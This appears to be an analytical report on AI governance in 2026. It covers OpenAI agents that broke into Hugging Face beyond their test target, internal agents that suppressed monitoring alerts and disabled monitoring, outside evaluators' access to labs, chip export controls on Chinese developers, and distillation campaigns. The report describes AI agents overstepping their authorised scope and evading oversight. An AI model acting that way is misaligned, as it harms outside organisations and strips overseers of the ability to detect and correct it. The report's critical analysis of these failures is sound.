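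Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to any talk of rogue AI. In his view, people chose to switch off the safeguards, and the agents followed a prompt that called for complex attacks. OpenAI's tests support his point about the safeguards. A model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. But the prompt concerned a test target, and the agents went beyond it when they broke into an unrelated company. OpenAI can be fully responsible for the attack without having intended it, much as a firm is responsible for a chemical leak.

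### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI now runs risky work in more isolated environments. Automated monitors must read a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff should pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

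OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the test was a favourable one, because OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve how the monitors detect this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The 30-minute rule seems at least as valuable, because the failure in May was that no one decided to stop.

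In September, OpenAI adopted a policy for disclosing such incidents and began with six more, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. A month later, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported another four, including two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover until months after they happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

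### Failed tests and ordinary work

Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that they had done so three times since April, each at a different organisation, during tests the company had misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found similar behaviour in a fully simulated network. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there with its cyber safeguards switched off. In this one scenario, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

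An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory, which would include Google and Meta, has identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other firms have also disclosed breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

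In all these tests, someone had asked a model to attack something, usually with its safeguards reduced, and the model went beyond the target. Better test environments should prevent many such accidents. Incidents in ordinary operation are harder to excuse. According to the Associated Press' summary of the state's claims, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No one has reported harm to outsiders, but the incident matters for the future because developers increasingly rely on automated monitoring to catch misaligned agents, and this kind of misbehaviour defeats it.

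### Models that outsiders cannot see

The systems that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the best-funded and most closely watched AI developers in the world. Outsiders still missed these systems because they mostly scrutinize products, which anyone can test, and may not even know that an internal model exists.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. OpenAI gave METR access to several versions of that model. By then, agents in training runs for unreleased research models had been evading restrictions for over a month. A pre-release check could not have caught this, because the model that later led the attack was never going to be released. California's law has the same weakness, because it does not require reports on new models until deployment, or reports of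 safety incidents until something has gone wrong.

Tests of a public model also reveal little about how the same model behaves inside the company, where the developer may remove the instructions and controls around it for research. The hundredfold difference shows that these instructions and controls can greatly change a model's behaviour.

Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. Training methods are trade secrets, and every additional person with wide access increases the risk of theft. An evaluator who could copy a model's weights while checking for misalignment would make misuse more likely. These risks justify limits on what evaluators may take away, but not on what they may see or whom they may question.

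In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers such access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations will study models during training and internal use as well as before release, so the agreements address the right gap. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors and assessing whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

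The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it plainly falls short of employee-level access. He notes that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused.

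In December, researchers at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, warned that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it without a definite finding, as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Finding sabotage in a small sample would be important, but finding none would tell Apollo little about the models and months it did not see. Such a sample could easily have missed OpenAI's two-month failure to act on what its own staff knew.

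### Are a few large firms easier to control?

If only a few firms can build the most capable systems, a government knows whom to inspect and stop. The Hugging Face case supports this view. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could cut off access to the model because it held the only known copies. Investigators had a building to visit and records to read. California had a defendant, and fifteen states have jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of this would have been possible if the agents had belonged to an anonymous group running a downloaded model on rented hardware.

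The opposing view is that concentration gives control of the most capable systems to firms competing for customers, and leaves everyone else dependent on their judgement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI did resume testing within days of a security incident that it had not fully understood.

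Competition could cancel the advantage of having few actors. If it raised each of five firms' yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 5%, their combined risk would rise from about 5% to about 23%. That is roughly the combined risk of 25 firms at 1% each. Having fewer firms reduces risk only if supervision keeps them careful.

Events in 2026 suggest that large firms can pause when they choose to. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its summer pause had lasted two weeks and that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that another agent got past an internet restriction on 20 September, after which OpenAI halted further training and other work that gave tools to its most capable models. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the October release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg said in September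 that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions cost money, so commercial pressure does not always determine what firms do. But the firms themselves decided when to stop and when they had done enough, and OpenAI's second pause came less than a month after it had restarted its largest run.

Competition can weaken such restraint. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a careful firm that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in a close race, when firms are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August.

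Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised in September to adopt internal controls and admit outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for the November assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that narrows its auditors' access breaks no law. It also suits the largest firms to define adequate supervision.

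Illinois has made audits mandatory, and members of Congress are considering a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A mandatory audit would not have helped in July if the auditor had seen only released models and written policies. To catch a case like this one, an auditor would need the power to choose which internal models and incident records to examine, to talk to staff without the firm's permission, and to get a dangerous run stopped. If auditors had these powers, having few developers would be a clear advantage, because a small number of competent auditors could cover them all.

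Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defend a different remedy for concentration. They have written that a future with broadly distributed power is safer, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compare AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison fits misuse of a public product better than misalignment inside a laboratory. Wider access to ChatGPT spreads the technology's benefits but gives users no say over which experiments OpenAI runs.

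Releasing the weights would distribute power in a stronger sense, but it would give up the one control that clearly worked in July, the ability to cut off access to the model. That control may not remain effective for long even if the leading firms keep their weights private. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-weight ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

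## DeepSeek and Moonshot: foreign developers under chip export controls

DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies that have built some of the strongest open-weight models in the world, although the United States restricts which chips they can buy. Those restrictions are the most serious attempt so far to keep frontier AI from a whole country, so the two companies' progress is a good test of how long export controls can delay a country's access to it.

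### What the controls restrict

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to ship chips to certain countries, including China, if the chips were very fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched its leading H100 in arithmetic but had slower links, so Chinese firms could buy it legally. In October 2023, the department dropped the test for links and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400. It was weak at arithmetic but could read its memory quickly, which made it better suited to inference than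 to training.

The policy has since changed direction several times. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and eased it in July, after which China restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that this chip is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. It is still far more powerful than the H20. Washington collected a 25% tariff on shipments to China, which could not exceed half of what American customers received. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

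Most of those chips never reached mainland China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026, although it had just sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in one quarter.

Chinese firms could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 limits this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Operators must also find out who owns their customers.

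The controls target chips because only a few companies can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can read a published method. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, controls reduce the number of operations a restricted developer gets for its money. Officials hope the resulting delay will preserve a military advantage. The delay could also give the leading country time to prepare for a dangerous capability before others have it.

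The H200 decision followed a different theory. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to believe that denying China chips outright was speeding up its own chip development. Under this theory, selling China a slightly older American chip might slow that development without giving up the US lead. That only works if China keeps buying American chips, which conflicts with the first theory's aim of leaving China with as few good chips as possible. Beijing apparently found the second theory plausible, since it turned away most of the chips and told Chinese companies to use domestic ones.

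The length of the delay depends on what the restricted developer still has. Suppose it has G times less compute than the leader, and its effective compute (chips multiplied by better methods) grows R-fold each year. It will reach the leader's present position after

ln G / ln R years.

If a developer's supply of chips is frozen, it can catch up only by improving its methods. If it has a tenth of the compute it needs and its methods improve 3x a year, the delay is 2.1 years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast in 2024 that restricted actors would trail by two to three years. If the developer's compute also grows 5x a year, as it has at the frontier, the delay falls to about ten months. Controls therefore have to limit the growth of a country's compute, because a one-off shortage causes a much shorter delay.

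### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would take 57 days for this.

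The figure is believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the individual weights) for each token, or fragment of a word, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI gives the same number. Dividing it by the GPU-hours implies that each chip did about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an ordinary rate for this hardware.

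But $5.6 million is the price of one successful run by a company that already knew what to do. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's compute spending on the model, the full compute bill was between $25 million and $58 million.

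Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so employing a hundred of them for a year would cost two to four times as much as the final run. The $2 rent also understates the capital needed, since a company that bought 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would pay about $61 million. An actor who wanted to repeat V3 from scratch should therefore expect to spend tens of millions of dollars. That's still cheap for a state or a large firm, but it rules out nearly all small groups.

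V3 is weak evidence that China can do without American chips. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, an American chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so V3 mainly shows what a good team could do with hardware that the first version of the controls allowed.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro in April 2026. Epoch estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total. At V3's rate per chip, that is about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million in rent, and would have occupied 10,000 H800s for only about five weeks.

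Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training compute can't be calculated from that figure alone, because it uses only a fraction of those parameters for each token. If K3 used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used 100 billion per token on the same number of tokens, its training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and crossed the EU threshold. The closest model with a published Epoch estimate is Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

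A compute estimate also doesn't show which chips were used. DeepSeek and Moonshot could have used old H800s, legal H20s, Huawei's chips, smuggled hardware or rented servers abroad, possibly several of these at different stages. New legal imports would have been enough for a run of this size. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could complete the larger of the two hypothetical K3 runs in about two months.

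### How far behind the leaders they are

The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

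The size of the gap depends on how Epoch defines "not significantly better." Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model with noisy scores can pass this test more easily than one with precise scores, even if it is no better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months before.

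Other weaknesses probably make the gap look too small as well. Epoch can't score models that the leading firms haven't released. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests could overstate it, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

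Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This gap is longer than the open-weight gap, partly because some of the best open-weight models in that period were American. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

An average also hides differences between skills. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, almost level with GPT-5's 89.8%. On a software engineering test, it scored 56.2%, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was then half a year old. The gap in cyber capability may be different again, but CAISI's early figure for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

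The gap is four to eight months, depending on the method, or perhaps a year if the private tests are right. CNAS expected two to three years. The main reason for the difference is surely that China's supply of chips never froze. DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year between V3 and V4 Pro. Combined with methods that improve 3x a year, this makes R about 6.7, so a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of about 15 months.

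That is still longer than the measured gap. Distillation and the spread of ideas between laboratories may each explain part of the difference. Epoch notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A follower also avoids the leader's dead ends. Chinese developers were not cut off from new chips, so none of this disproves the CNAS forecast for an actor that is.

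### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly as much as xAI had. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch reached this estimate by combining the results of two methods. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or disappeared. Epoch lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If half of the alleged chips arrived, the total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 200,000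 at 80%. Epoch considers all three rates possible.

The second way starts from the market inside China, where it is legal to sell these chips, and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. CNAS pioneered this approach and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch's two results, 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but their agreement is only mildly reassuring because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

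Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, most of which have not been proven in court. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of it reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. A smaller case involved an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation.

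Trade statistics also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Prices help explain the smuggling trade. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the arithmetic capacity of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The hardware in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would bring that hardware to $27,000 to $35,000 per H100-equivalent. For training, the illegal chips were therefore less than half the price of the legal ones. The gap is smaller for inference, where the H20's fast memory matters more.

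Enforcement has been slow. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company.

Epoch's total excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. November's rule should reduce this rental, but DeepSeek could have trained V3 in five months within its limit of about 760 H100s. A firm could also rent below the limit at several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for one big training run but adequate for experiments or for serving customers. The limit restricts frontier training much more, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten years on 760 H100s.

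Chinese-made chips are a weak substitute for Western ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory should be less of a problem by 2030, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips still to be three to four years behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Software is another handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

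### What the shortage costs Chinese developers

Company spending is the best evidence that compute is scarce in China. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts compute spending in 2025 at $6.8 billion for Anthropic, $0.18 billion for MiniMax and $0.19 billion for Zhipu. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) points out that these figures cover a full year for Anthropic but only nine months for MiniMax and six for Zhipu. If the two Chinese firms kept spending at the same rate, they spent about $0.62 billion together over the year, and Anthropic spent eleven times as much. Anthropic's spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

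Export controls cannot explain all of that difference. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have matched American spending even with unrestricted access to chips. MiniMax and Zhipu are also much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. The black-market premium is better evidence that the controls limit access to chips, since buyers would not pay up to twice the manufacturer's price and risk losing the shipment if they could easily buy the same chip legally.

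Part of China's current compute shortage is its own choice. Beijing did not let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which had almost as much arithmetic capacity as everything smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. If it had thought its AI companies were desperate for compute, it would have let the chips in. Beijing may care more about building a domestic chip industry than about the next model, or it may expect Washington to cut off the supply again.

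The 2,048 chips that trained V3 are about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled total, so controls that leak this much cannot prevent a determined company from training one good model. They can still limit how many experiments it runs first, how large its next model is and how many customers it serves. Epoch doubts that cleverness can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, because the richer firms also have excellent researchers and can copy whatever the poorer ones publish. It thinks distillation narrows the gap severalfold but probably does not close it. Tang Jie, whom Epoch describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap with the United States may be widening.

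Export controls have probably kept Chinese developers from reaching dangerous capabilities first, and they give defenders some months of warning. But they have not kept those capabilities out of China, and they don't restrict what a developer does with a model once it exists. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models, so anyone can download the same capabilities after those months of delay.

### Which other states could build alone

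The United States has most of the world's AI compute. In a 2025 estimate cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), it had about 75%, China 15% and the European Union under 5%. According to Epoch's newer analysis of customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% measured by electrical power, probably because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same arithmetic. On any of these measures, China has several times less compute than the United States but more than any other rival.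 Using Epoch's database, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the two countries now account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

No state can build dangerous AI systems alone today if that includes making the chips. Even Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and chipmakers depend on machines from the Netherlands and Japan. China has done the most to reduce this dependence, but Epoch estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

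More states could train a frontier model on imported chips. The Gulf monarchies have the money and the energy to do so. In 2023, a state research institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B, which took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a ninetieth of the total for GPT-4, released the same year. The Emirates have since announced data centres with a combined 5 gigawatts of power, and Saudi Arabia has announced 3.5 gigawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 5 gigawatts could run 3.6 million of them, nearly twice what China had at the end of 2025, though projects of this size are often scaled back or delayed. India and South Korea have announced several gigawatts too. The Gulf's chips come from American firms, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Washington extended its licensing rules to the Emirates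 and Saudi Arabia in 2023. Washington can block further shipments, but recovering chips already delivered would be much harder.

Russia and North Korea are under the same restrictions as China and have nothing comparable to Huawei or to China's pool of AI engineers. Either could probably smuggle in enough chips to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run, since one alleged broker in Epoch's list moved 4,800 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder because it needs 29,000 H100s in one place for 100 days, with a reliable supply of replacements.

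They have little reason to try while others publish strong models. Storing Kimi K3's weights at four bits each takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, which ten H200s can hold, and running the model takes a few more. Smuggling that many chips doesn't require a state's resources, and Epoch's list of smuggling cases includes a college student with six chips.

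## Copying a frontier model through distillation or theft

Chinese developers trail the American leaders by less time than one would expect given their shortage of chips. One likely reason is that they distill American models. If they stole the weights, they would have the American models themselves.

### How distillation works

The distiller sends a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, to the stronger model (the teacher) and records the replies. After discarding the bad ones, it fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. At each point in a reply, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the teacher's actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, training adjusts its weights to reduce

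−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T).

Training on the teacher's outputs makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote and, if it generalises, to handle new tasks in the same way. A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. The most valuable material is the reasoning the teacher writes out before answering, so OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only a summary of it.

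Copying is cheap because the original model's developer has already paid to find good solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good solution before training can reward it. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the developer pays for about 1,000 attempts to get one success, whereas a distiller buys only the worked solution.

Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning of DeepSeek's early reasoning model, R1. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on that many tokens takes about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/3,700 of the compute used to train V3. This costs around $1,200 at $2 per chip-hour, while the tokens would cost $100,000 at an assumed $25 per million. The data therefore costs far more than the training, which gives the company selling the tokens some leverage.

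### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but resellers there offer it through networks of fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

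That was in February. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
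| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the answers for training. One Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a targeted person, which Moonshot then forwarded to Anthropic, an American company. If this account is right, anyone who tested these models through the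 developers' own services, rather than on downloaded weights, may partly have been testing Claude.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February, it told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to extract its models' output (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July attempt to recover hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one actor was behind the whole campaign. It did not say how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based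 Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, which in one case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. These details make the accusations credible, but an outsider would need the logs to confirm them. OpenAI offered less evidence, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

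In early July, independent researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies. Their findings confirm that the weakness existed but don't identify who exploited it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms, including StepFun, and say the Chinese government probably knew. But they list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out months after V3 and R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates. The agencies also call V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, yet most of the models on their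 list did not exist when DeepSeek trained the original V3.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Zhipu did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI. DeepSeek has written that it used external data to improve R1, according to congressional testimony by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, but this is not an admission that it broke anyone's terms.

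The companies making these accusations have their own interests. Anthropic has long supported export controls and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. Training on another firm's outputs is not only a Chinese practice. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American firm Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Using fake identities and stolen payment cards to get access to a model is harder to excuse.

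### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the critical core of the Chinese firms' development. Epoch makes a more modest estimate, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but there is little evidence for this. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements may have contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time, although some benchmarks show a much bigger difference.

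A several-fold saving would be about the right size to explain the observed lag. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold. At DeepSeek's estimated growth in effective compute of 6.7-fold a year, the lag falls from about 15 months to

ln 3.3 / ln 6.7 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. A factor of five would reduce it to a little over four months. The measured lag is four to eight months, so distillation could account for the whole difference. But published research and undercounted chips would shorten the lag in the same way, and if the true lag is a year, as private tests suggest, a saving of only 1.5-fold would be enough.

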